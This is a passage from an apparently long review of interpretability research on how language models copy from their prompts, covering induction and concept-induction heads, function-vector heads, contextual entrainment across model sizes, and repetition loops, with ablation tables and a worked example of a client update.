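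Only a small set of heads scored highly on prefix matching, while many more could copy. The heads with high prefix-matching scores overlapped with the ones that mattered for the tasks. When Bansal and colleagues removed the least important 20% of heads, the model kept most of its total prefix-matching score, which fell steeply only after they had removed 40%. They say they are not claiming that this association is causal.

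Crosbie and Shutova tested the effect of removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304 heads. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average output on other text. For comparison, they also removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

In one task, the models received ten labelled examples and had to tell sequences such as "X H X H" from sequences with no repetition. In another, they received 20 examples and had to sort pairs of words into four types by the words' categories. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on the first task and 25% on the second.

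| Accuracy (%) | All heads working | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

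In Llama-3-8B, 1% of the heads is about ten, and removing them eliminated most of the model's advantage over guessing on the letter task. Removing random heads also hurt performance, especially at 3%, but much less.

In a second test, the researchers left the heads in place but blocked the attention pattern that defines induction, stopping each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. Blocking this pattern in 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads lowered accuracy on the letter task to 65.3%, close to the result of removing those heads entirely. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern often did more harm than removing the heads. These results tie the loss in accuracy to prefix matching rather than to other functions the same heads might have.

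The effect extended to ordinary language tasks. Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether a sentence was subjective with ten examples than with none. Removing the top 1% of induction heads cut that benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On judging the sentiment of film reviews, removing the top induction heads made the model slightly worse with ten examples than with none.

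Crosbie and Shutova's experiments are good evidence that induction heads help models use examples. They are less direct evidence about how models copy documents, because the models only had to choose a label. The researchers also point out that an ablation can't rule out contributions from other mechanisms.

Other heads also contribute. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, although the two kinds tend to occur together. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks with a few examples more than removing induction heads did. Models also tend to predict a text better as it goes on, and removing induction heads weakened this improvement more, with the damage growing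 with distance from the start. A long sample followed by a long answer is more like a long text than a task with a few short examples, so induction heads may matter more there than they do for choosing a label.

### The circuit in a commercial model

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, followed the induction circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt mentioned a visit to Aunt Sally and ended with a second "Aunt", which the model completed with "Sally". They found that one group of heads performed the first step, carrying information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" that marked it as an aunt's name. Another group performed the second step: at the second "Aunt", these heads attended to "Sally" and copied it.

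The second group of heads responded to names in general, and especially to the names of aunts and uncles, rather than only to an exact repeat of the word "Aunt". With the longer name "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads also used a literal match: at "Mary", they attended to the token that had followed "Mary" before. Each kind of match added to the attention independently.

Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" signal in the heads they had identified, about 3% to 10% of all heads. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names instead. When they held the attention of all the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same result. Other heads therefore normally make up for part of the loss, so removing a single head can make the circuit look less important than it is. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a related pattern: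 some induction heads in a model with 160 million parameters grew stronger as others weakened.

This study examines a few prompts closely, so it shows that the circuit operates in a large commercial model but not how much of the model's copying the circuit explains.

### Copying with fewer induction heads

If training rewards copying, a model with an easier way to copy might need induction heads less. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, tested this by adding a component that points to an earlier position and outputs the token there. They report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text used for training, also appear in the preceding 4,000 or so tokens, though this includes common words such as "the".

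The new component works alongside the model's usual output:

p(token) = (1 − λ) × p_usual(token) + λ × p_copy(token)

The model sets λ, the weight on the copying component, separately for each token, depending on whether copying is likely to help. For example, if the usual output gives "low" a probability of 10% and the copying component gives it 90%, a λ of 0.3 makes the combined probability 34% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90%).

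Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without a copying component, and tested them on random sequences that appeared twice. At a total length of 128 tokens, the largest models without the component had 13 to 15 induction heads with a score above 0.3. The models with it had four and copied better.

The copying component seems to have taken over work that ordinary models spread across many heads, so the number of induction heads is a poor measure of how much a model copies.

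In the same test, when the total length was 2,048 tokens, one of the ordinary models predicted the repeated half worse than if it had given every token the same probability. Random tokens are an extreme case, since real documents contain many other clues about what comes next, but the result shows that ordinary induction heads can fail to copy accurately even when the prompt contains a match.

Induction heads also depend on other parts of the model. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used a model's weights to work out which components could pass information to each other, and grouped the heads on that basis. One group contained all five known induction heads, and removing that group eliminated 94.7% of the model's copying from the prompt. In six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, deleting two dimensions of the vectors that components read and write eliminated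 82% to 96% of this copying.

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) compared attention heads with feed-forward networks in eight small models. Removing the head with the highest induction score clearly damaged copying in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward network in the same layer had a similar or larger effect. In Pythia-70M, for example, removing the network lowered the copying score by 2.16, while removing the head lowered it by 1.41.

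The comparison is uneven because a feed-forward network is much larger than one head and processes every token, so removing it may disrupt prediction in general. A feed-forward network also cannot retrieve "Dental" from an earlier position by itself. But the result suggests that copying needs more than the two heads in the textbook circuit, and that removing one head is a weak test when the model has several others like it.

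### What the circuit does not explain

Literal induction accounts best for exact phrases, names and numbers that follow a cue the new text repeats. It can also copy an error. If the model writes "That brings the total for the week to", the circuit will promote "46", the incorrect total from the sample. But literal induction would not explain why the total for a new set of hours is again one too high, since that number never appeared in the sample.

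Length is harder to explain, because the circuit doesn't count the words or bullets the model has already written. In the Harlow update, two of the three bullets are followed by another bullet, and the third is followed by "That brings". At the end of a new bullet, an induction head could promote either continuation. It may help to keep a list going, but something else would have to stop the list at three bullets or bring the whole update to 180 words.

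Tone is spread over many word choices, so a new update can be as friendly as the sample without sharing a phrase with it. In that case, there is no literal match to copy from. A random word also becomes more likely after appearing in the prompt, even without a matching cue. Researchers have linked this effect to a different set of components, called entrainment heads.

Ideas pose the same problem as tone, because the Calder update could repeat the sample's claim about the launch in new words. The looser matching in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in the translation head shows that attention can work on meaning as well as on exact tokens. Researchers have since identified "concept induction heads" that copy meanings instead of tokens.

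## Copying the meaning of an example in new words

The induction circuit copies the token that followed a matching token earlier in the text. To reuse an idea without its wording, a model needs a way to copy its meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that copy the meaning of words and names. They call these "concept induction heads" and the ordinary kind "token induction heads".

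Feucht and colleagues propose that language models have two routes for copying text, one for tokens and one for meanings. The idea comes from research on reading. People can sound out a word letter by letter or recognise it as a whole. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school", so he could still reach a word's meaning but not its letters.

### Telling the two kinds of head apart

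Their test uses words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing" (a bird), which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers wrote a sequence of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeated the random sequence. At the end of the repeat, a head that copies single tokens should make "w" more likely. A head that copies the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later.

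To check this, they saved each head's output at the last random token, just before the second "w". They then ran the model on a prompt with different random tokens in its first half and no earlier "waxwing", and inserted the saved output of one head at the same position. The two scores are average changes in probability:

- concept-copying score = P(second token of the word, with the saved output) − P(second token of the word, without it)
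- token-copying score = P(next random token, with the saved output) − P(next random token, without it)

The first is an average over 1,024 multi-token names and other terms. The second uses random tokens in place of a real term, so the model cannot rely on meaning. Single heads have small effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the second token by about 0.1 percentage points on average.

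A head might get a high concept-copying score by copying any two tokens in a row, so Feucht and colleagues also measured the effect on the second of several random tokens. The largest effect for random tokens was at most a third of the largest for real terms.

They tested four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In three of them, heads with high concept-copying scores tended to have low token-copying scores, and in Llama-3-8B the two scores were unrelated. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token-copying heads attended to "window", while its concept-copying heads attended to "ane", because models tend to gather the meaning of a word at its last token.

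### Removing each kind of head

The researchers then gave the models vocabulary lists. Each prompt contained ten numbered words and a second list with the first nine answers, and the model had to supply the tenth. Depending on the task, the answer was an English translation, a synonym, an antonym, the same word in capitals or an exact copy. One version used nonsense made of random tokens, which a model can copy only token by token.

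In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copying. Removing token heads ruined the model's ability to copy nonsense but had little effect on the other tasks. The model could still copy English words after losing either kind of head, which suggests that either kind is enough to copy ordinary text.

The separation was less clean in other models. Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7B also made it worse at copying nonsense, and removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two routes may not have fully separated.

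*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the routes can compete. Its prompts introduced a technician with one pronoun and a customer with another, and the models had to choose the technician's pronoun. In OLMo-2-7B, removing 11 concept-level heads, which linked the person to the pronoun, cut accuracy from 80% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads had no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing the concept-level heads did no more harm than removing random ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single head that repeated the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. The ablations used only 50 examples. The researchers also picked the heads with their own pronoun test, so these may not be the heads that Feucht and colleagues found.

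### From copying to paraphrase

Feucht and colleagues also showed each model a sentence twice and let it write the sentence a third time. The original sentence included the words "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". The intact Llama-2-7B copied the sentence exactly. After the researchers removed the 32 of its 1,024 heads with the highest token-copying scores, it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and reordered the rest. It left out "not without pleasure" but kept the main claim, that the writer had caught himself borrowing light from the poet.

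Feucht and colleagues repeated the test with a four-line Python loop that collects every second item of a list. Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-3-8B rewrote the loop as a list comprehension, which builds a list in one expression. They judged its version equivalent to the original, but not those of the other three models. Llama-2-7B also switched to a list comprehension, but its condition tested a variable that the new line never set.

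These are single examples, and the researchers chose to remove 32 heads because that changed the wording without stopping the copying altogether. After that, Pythia-6.9B's output lost most of the sentence's meaning. OLMo-2-7B's output kept the pleasure but had the writer rereading the poet's lines instead of his own comments.

The examples still show why a check on wording can miss a copy. The original sentence has 27 three-word runs, Llama-2-7B's paraphrase has 23, and six appear in both. Their Jaccard score is 6 / (27 + 23 − 6), or 0.14, compared with 1 for an exact copy. The longest shared run is five words, so a search for shared runs of 13 words would find nothing.

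The same could happen to the Harlow update. A model that avoids the sample's sentences could still tell Calder that "this week came to 46 hours". Similarly, if a loop in sample code stops one item too early, a model could write a list comprehension with the same limits that skips the same item. Preventing a model from repeating a sample's words therefore does not ensure that it drops the sample's ideas or bugs. This is an inference from experiments on damaged models, since nobody in these studies told an intact model to avoid the wording and then checked which heads it used.

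Other heads may also carry an error over. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that respond when the prompt names a possible answer, and reports that none of them meets both standard criteria for an induction head.

### Heads that carry the task

Copying a word's meaning is different from identifying the task. To translate "child" from Spanish into Italian, a model needs both the word's meaning and the information that the task is translation into Italian. Function-vector heads supply the information about the task. Their combined output, the function vector, is a compact representation of the task.

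To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* used prompts with ten examples of a task and averaged each head's output over these prompts. Yin and Steinhardt then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and inserted one head's average output. The head's function-vector score is how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. In most of their models, adding the combined output of the highest-scoring heads to a shuffled prompt restored most of the lost accuracy.

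Feucht and colleagues separated the two roles by moving head outputs between translation prompts in Llama-2-7B. They took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to write the Chinese word for "child", so the meaning changed but the language did not. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt to a German-to-Russian one made the model answer in English instead of Russian while keeping the meaning, though not for every pair of languages. The two kinds of head overlap, since the same head ranked first on both scores in each Llama model.

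If these roles extend to documents, one set of heads might carry "write a weekly update to a client" and another might carry "the booking page is on track". A user who supplies a sample usually wants the model to copy only the first.

### Which heads learn from examples?

Based on the ablations described above, Crosbie and Shutova attributed much of a model's ability to learn from examples to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt attributed most of it to function-vector heads. The two studies removed different sets of heads.

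| | Crosbie and Shutova | Yin and Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B | 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Letter patterns, word pairs and ordinary language tasks | 19 language tasks |
| Heads removed | Top 1% or 3% by prefix matching, including any that also carry the task | 1% to 20% by one score, sparing the top 2% by the other |
| Main result | Large losses, well beyond those from removing random heads | Large losses without function-vector heads; little effect without the remaining induction heads |

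The choice matters because heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt found no overlap between the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads in seven of their 12 models, and 5% to 15% overlap in the other five. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing the top induction heads can also remove heads that represent the task.

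Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. But when they spared the strongest function-vector heads, the two had about the same effect in models with more than 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they spared the strongest induction heads, and the gap widened in larger models.

This does not explain Crosbie and Shutova's finding that blocking only the induction pattern hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads, though some of the heads they chose may also encode the task. Their pattern tasks also favour copying, because the correct label always appears among the examples.

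Yin and Steinhardt's results are consistent with induction heads being important for copying. Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by how much a model's predictions improve later in a text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's models with more than 345 million parameters. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "in-context learning" means.

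*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) suggests that the two accounts describe parts of one process. Gao and Gao studied sentence labelling in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo". In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers store the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. When the model reaches a new sentence, about 90 later heads attend to the labels where the same class is stored and copy them. These later heads are in effect induction heads that match a class instead of a token.

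Gao and Gao checked this by changing one example at a time. When they replaced a sentence with one of the opposite class but kept its label, the model's preference between the two labels shifted substantially. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class and length had almost no effect, so the model's answer depended on the sentence's class rather than its wording.

Standard induction scores, which use repeated random tokens, can miss heads of this kind. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the 16 heads with high standard scores made the model favour the correct label more strongly. The study covers prompts with up to 12 short examples and leaves out instructions and long-form tasks.

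### Training a model to copy less

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) changed how models were trained in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* to test whether a model has to learn to copy before it can learn anything else from examples. Ablations can't answer this because they only show what a finished model uses. The paper distinguishes extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt, from abstractive tasks, where the model must produce something new. For example, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should answer "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt.

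One experiment compared two models with 1 billion parameters trained on the same text. The second was called Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Its training ignored the prediction penalty at any token that completed a repeated pair of tokens. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text, and ignoring their penalty removed most of the reward for word-for-word copying.

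By the end of training, Hapax was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing a repeated random sequence. Training on fewer tokens did not cause the drop. A third model ignored as many tokens as Hapax did, but at random positions, and after 5,000 steps it copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax.

| Average accuracy (%) on abstractive tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax |
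|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, usual examples | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| All 34 tasks, no example with the correct answer | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Tenses, plurals, synonyms and antonyms, usual examples | 30.3 | 39.8 |

The second row shows that part of the ordinary model's score came from copying. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the five examples by chance. The ordinary model's accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when every example had the opposite label.

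That comparison favours Hapax, because its training also made it less likely to repeat text. The third row is a fairer comparison, since answers rarely recur in those tasks, and Hapax still did better. It did much worse on extractive tasks. When asked to pick the first of three words, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

Word-for-word copying and copying of meaning can develop separately. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, compared with one in Hapax, which was trained against word-for-word copying. Hapax still formed function-vector heads, and its concept-copying scores were similar to the ordinary model's.

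Yin and Steinhardt had observed a closer connection in ordinary training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction might be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. The Hapax results suggest that a model can develop that mechanism without the sudden rise in induction that normally comes first.

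Şahin and colleagues also tried to suppress copying by penalising the attention pattern of induction heads. The pattern weakened, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. Blocking one known mechanism may therefore lead a model to use another.

The main comparison uses only one training run for each model, although a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Both 1-billion-parameter models also did poorly on many of the tasks, so the results are little evidence of how strong either ability would be in a much larger model.

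### From words to documents

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 8 billion parameters and asked for a word, a label or a pronoun, which is different from copying a document's structure. Linguists have found that language models tend to reuse sentence structures from the prompt even when the words differ, an effect called structural priming. The studies reviewed in *Towards Human Cognition* (2025) measured this effect in models' behaviour but did not trace it to particular attention heads. Nobody appears to have traced a circuit that copies the order of a document's sections or the number of its bullets.

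One output from Feucht and colleagues' experiments hints that a model can copy the content of an example but not its layout. Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-3-8B copied a numbered list of ten words in the right order but left out the numbers.

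## How much a text in the prompt raises its own probability

Contextual entrainment is the increase in a text's probability when it appears in the prompt. Researchers can measure it by comparing the probability a model gives to a word or sentence with and without that text in the prompt, even if they haven't found which components of the model cause it.

### Measuring the rise

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, write the rise for a token w as

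log p(w | context, query) − log p(w | query)

The query is the part of the prompt that stays the same, and the context is the text that comes before it. Suppose the query is Tom's request plus a draft of the Calder update that stops just before the client's name, and the context is the Harlow sample. The model gives "Har" a probability of 0.01% without the sample and 0.3% with it. The natural log of the probability rises by −5.81 − (−9.21) = 3.40, so the sample makes "Har" about 30 times (e^3.40) as probable. The model could still give "Calder" a probability of 90%.

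Other studies compare logits. Adding the same number to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits affect them. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, therefore subtract the logit of the token in the context from the logit of the correct token. If the difference is 7, the correct token is about 1,100 times as probable as the token in the context.

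### Four kinds of context

*Llama See, Llama Do* used questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of a country or the colour of a fruit. It put a short text before each question and tracked one token from that text. The averages below are for Llama-3.1-8B over all the questions, and the examples go with the query "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are".

| Context | Example | Change in logit of the token from the context | Its probability, without and with the context | Probability of the correct answer, without and with the context |
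|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | +4.08 | 0.5%, 3% | 39%, 47% |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | +4.92 | 0.008%, 0.25% | 38%, 35% |
| Random | "Promotion" | +4.01 | 0.03%, 0.35% | 38%, 34% |

The same thing happened in all five models, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The tokens typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could make them 10 to 100 times as probable.

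A related context also helped the model reach the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that people in Russia speak Russian came first, the top continuations changed to words connected with Spanish. A user who supplies a sample wants this kind of help, but the added sentence also raised the probability of "Russian", the wrong answer.

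The fourth kind of context was counterfactual, such as "On the inside, bananas are green." These false statements raised the probability of their last word more than true ones did. The false statements were about a different subject from the query, so they did not conflict with what the model had learned about mangoes.

### Copying without a repeated trigger

An induction head promotes "Dental" because the text has just repeated the token that came before "Dental". Contextual entrainment does not require this repetition. For example, "Promotion" appears once, at the start of the prompt, and nothing in the question repeats what came before "Promotion". In the related contexts, the two effects may combine, since "are" comes before both "white" and the missing answer.

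Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, tried to separate the two effects in five open models. They removed the earlier matching cue from the prompt but kept the candidate token, its position and the final cue the same. Copying became weaker but did not disappear. They call the remaining copying "parroting", a separate behaviour from induction, though they found that the same attention heads can do both.

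To find the attention heads responsible for contextual entrainment, *Llama See, Llama Do* gave every head in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch. It trained the switches to increase the correct token's lead over the token from the context while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, the trained switches turned off 36 of the 1,024 heads.

| Questions about capital cities | All heads working | 36 heads removed |
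|---|---|---|
| Correct token's lead, without context | 10.76 | 11.62 |
| Correct token's lead, with context | 7.69 | 13.20 |
| Average rank of the other token, without context | 1,757 | 1,707 |
| Average rank of the other token, with context | 38 | 1,290 |

Removing the heads kept the wrong capital from rising in the ranking. It also made the correct token's lead larger than it was without any context, because the training kept rewarding a larger lead even past that level. Across the 15 kinds of question, the search selected between 3% and 11% of the heads. Removing the 36 heads for capital cities lowered accuracy on spelling correction and translation by at most about three percentage points.

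Five further searches on the same questions selected 60 to 96 heads each. Any two of the sets had a Jaccard overlap of 0.32 to 0.55, far above the 0.03 to 0.05 expected by chance. Because the sets overlap only partly, heads outside the selected set can evidently perform some of the same functions.

The researchers concluded that these heads are specific to each kind of question. Zheng and Shi tested 19 relations in the same model and revised that conclusion. A set of 80 heads found on a mixture of relations restored the correct token's lead slightly better on average than sets found for each relation separately. Heads that the separate searches rarely selected had almost no effect. But a set found on one relation still worked best on that relation, so the mechanism seems to combine shared heads with more specialised ones.

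Irrelevant text in a prompt can lower the logit of the correct answer as well as make wrong words more likely. *The Intrusion Pathway* reports that putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, although the sentence suggests no other capital. The researchers identified attention heads that shifted some of their attention from the query to the irrelevant text. These heads promoted words from that text, but the logit of the correct answer fell mainly because they contributed less from the query. A sample output could therefore interfere with a request even when none of its words appear in the answer.

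### Whole sentences

A sample contains whole sentences, and Liu and Chu extended the measurement to them. They put a statement such as "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and calculated how likely the model was to reply with that same statement. For a statement of L tokens, the rise is

(1/L) × the sum over all L tokens of [log p(token | context, query, earlier tokens of the reply) − log p(token | query, earlier tokens of the reply)]

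One study tested 26 models from seven families on factual questions and on opinion questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family is in the respondent's life. In the six models studied most closely, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, putting a true statement in the prompt raised its score by 2.02 on average. This increase makes each token about 7.5 times as probable, on a geometric average, and a six-token statement about 180,000 times as probable. A six-token reply that started with a chance of one in ten billion would still have a chance of only about one in 55,000 after the same increase.

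Part of this rise may come from induction. To score the third token of the reply, the researchers supply the first two. From then on, the reply so far matches the start of the statement in the prompt, which can trigger induction heads.

Liu and Chu also let the models answer the factual questions freely and checked whether the replies contained the right answer.

| Accuracy (%) | No context | True statement about another subject | False statement about the same subject |
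|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Average of six models | 74.1 | 55.9 | 46.5 |

The context therefore changed what the models wrote, though much less after instruction tuning. The figures do not show how many wrong answers the context caused. A model that reads "Tokyo is part of France" and answers "France" may also be using the prompt as information, which users often want.

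The researchers then searched for heads to remove, separately for each of 16 kinds of fact. At least half of the searches selected the same 2% to 4% of heads. Removing these shared heads reduced the average rise from 2.02 to 1.11, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Removing the sets found for individual kinds of fact reduced it to 0.05.

Accuracy recovered much less. On the questions used for this test, it averaged 77.5% without a context and 60.7% with one. Removing the shared heads raised it to 64.5%, less than a quarter of the way back. Removing the individual sets almost eliminated the rise in probability but raised accuracy to only 62.1%. It also lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points when there was no context, and this damage may have hidden some of the benefit. Still, the probability that a model will repeat a statement appears to be a poor guide to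 how much that statement will reduce the model's accuracy.

### Larger models

Liu and Chu compared 20 models of different sizes from four families and found that the rise was smaller in larger models. For opinion statements, each token became about 50 times as probable in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters (a rise of 3.91) and about 29 times as probable in the one with 32 billion (a rise of 3.35).

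An opinion statement in the prompt also made other opinion statements more probable, including ones that were neither in the prompt nor about the question. This effect, by contrast, grew with model size, from roughly 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models to roughly 0.8–1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models are better at picking up a text's topic or style. If so, as models grow, similarity in topic or style may replace some of the copied wording, and a search for shared wording would miss it.

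*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the direction of the trend depends on the kind of context. The study used the same four kinds as *Llama See, Llama Do*, except that its false statements were about the subject of the query, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich." It measured the rise in the wrong token's logit in two older families of open models.

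| Rise in logit | Cerebras-GPT, 111 million | Cerebras-GPT, 13 billion | Pythia, 410 million | Pythia, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | 4.78 | 3.69 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | 2.09 | 2.72 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | 1.68 | 2.78 |

The rise is roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to a power b. In Cerebras-GPT, b is −0.33 for false statements and 0.22 for random tokens. A model ten times as large would therefore have about 0.47 times the rise for a false statement and 1.65 times the rise for a random token.

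About a third of the fall for false statements arises because the wrong answer's logit without any context was already higher in the largest Cerebras-GPT model (6.19) than in the smallest (3.65), perhaps because larger models assign higher logits to plausible kinds of answer, such as Munich. The other two-thirds comes from a drop in the logit with the context present, from 13.35 in the smallest model to 8.49 in the largest. The false answer's logit was 5.53 above the correct answer's in the smallest model and 1.03 below it in the largest.

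Kukreja and colleagues describe the largest models as twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens, because a token's appearance in the prompt raises its logit twice as much in those models. But the largest models are less likely to write the token in place of the answer, because they favor the correct answer much more strongly even without the random token. With a random token in the prompt, the correct answer's logit lead over that token grew from 5.54 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 8.24 in the largest.

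Both scaling studies found that true statements of the same kind as the answer, such as another country's capital, have less effect on larger models. Kukreja and colleagues also found that random tokens and irrelevant facts have more effect on larger models, but Liu and Chu did not test either. *Llama See, Llama Do* offers a small check from a third model family. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, the rise in logit fell from 4.10 to 3.63 for related contexts and grew from 1.89 to 3.91 for random tokens.

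The two studies do disagree about false statements on the subject of the query, for which Liu and Chu found a slight increase with model size. Their different metrics could explain much of this disagreement. Kukreja and colleagues score only the false answer, whereas Liu and Chu average over every token in "Tokyo is part of France". Most of those tokens would also belong in a correct reply, so the average could rise with size even if the prompt raised the probability of "France" less in larger models. One study also used a question as the query and the other an unfinished sentence, and Liu and Chu's models are mostly newer. Neither study applies both metrics to the same models, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

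The resistance of larger models to false statements may be of limited use to someone supplying a sample. A model can reject Munich in favor of Berlin because it learned about Berlin in training. But it learned nothing about Calder Freight's tracking page, so it has no stored fact that could contradict the sample's claim that the launch is on track.

### Each repetition makes the next more likely

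The studies above put a text in the prompt once. Earlier researchers studied repeated text because the models of the time often got stuck on one sentence. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times. When a sentence appeared a second time, more than 90% of its tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. Their probabilities rose with each further repetition, then levelled off.

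The researchers called this self-reinforcement. It was stronger for sentences that already had a high probability under the model, which helps explain why a model that always picks the most probable token is prone to loops. Writers rarely repeat a whole sentence immediately. Xu and colleagues put the rate at 0.02% in the Wikipedia articles, so the model was not simply reproducing how often people repeat sentences.

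*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in models with up to 65 billion parameters. When the sentence "Answer is A" was repeated, the probability that LLaMA-7B would write "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Yan and colleagues found that even sentences of random tokens reached probabilities close to 1. They suggest that their much larger models and training data may explain the difference.

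Yan and colleagues then kept only two tokens of each sentence fixed and replaced the others with new random tokens at every repetition. If the two tokens were next to each other, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. If other tokens came between them, it rose to about 0.2, regardless of how many there were. Both effects were stronger in larger models. This resembles a set of samples in which the details vary but a few phrases stay the same. If Tom pasted in five old updates, "Kind regards" and "within the budget we agreed" would each become more likely with every repetition, even though he may want the model to copy only the first.

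The same effect helps models keep to a format. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B multiple-choice examples and hid the text of the questions and options. The model was as likely as before to answer with one of the letters A to D. It became much less likely to do so when they replaced the option letters and the word "Answer:" with equivalents. Yan and colleagues trace the effect to the way words recur in training text, a pattern they confirmed in Wikipedia.

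Newer models still get stuck in loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that a reasoning model's probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop and that the model grows more confident as the text repeats. To explain this, the researchers trained a model on made-up sequences, 0.1% of which looped forever. These were too few to affect the model early in a sequence, but after several loops the model became less and less likely to leave the loop.

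Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose 0.1% of sequences are endless, and an ordinary sequence returns to its starting point half the time. After ten returns in a row, the probability that a sequence is endless is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5¹⁰), or 51%. After 15 returns, it is 97%.

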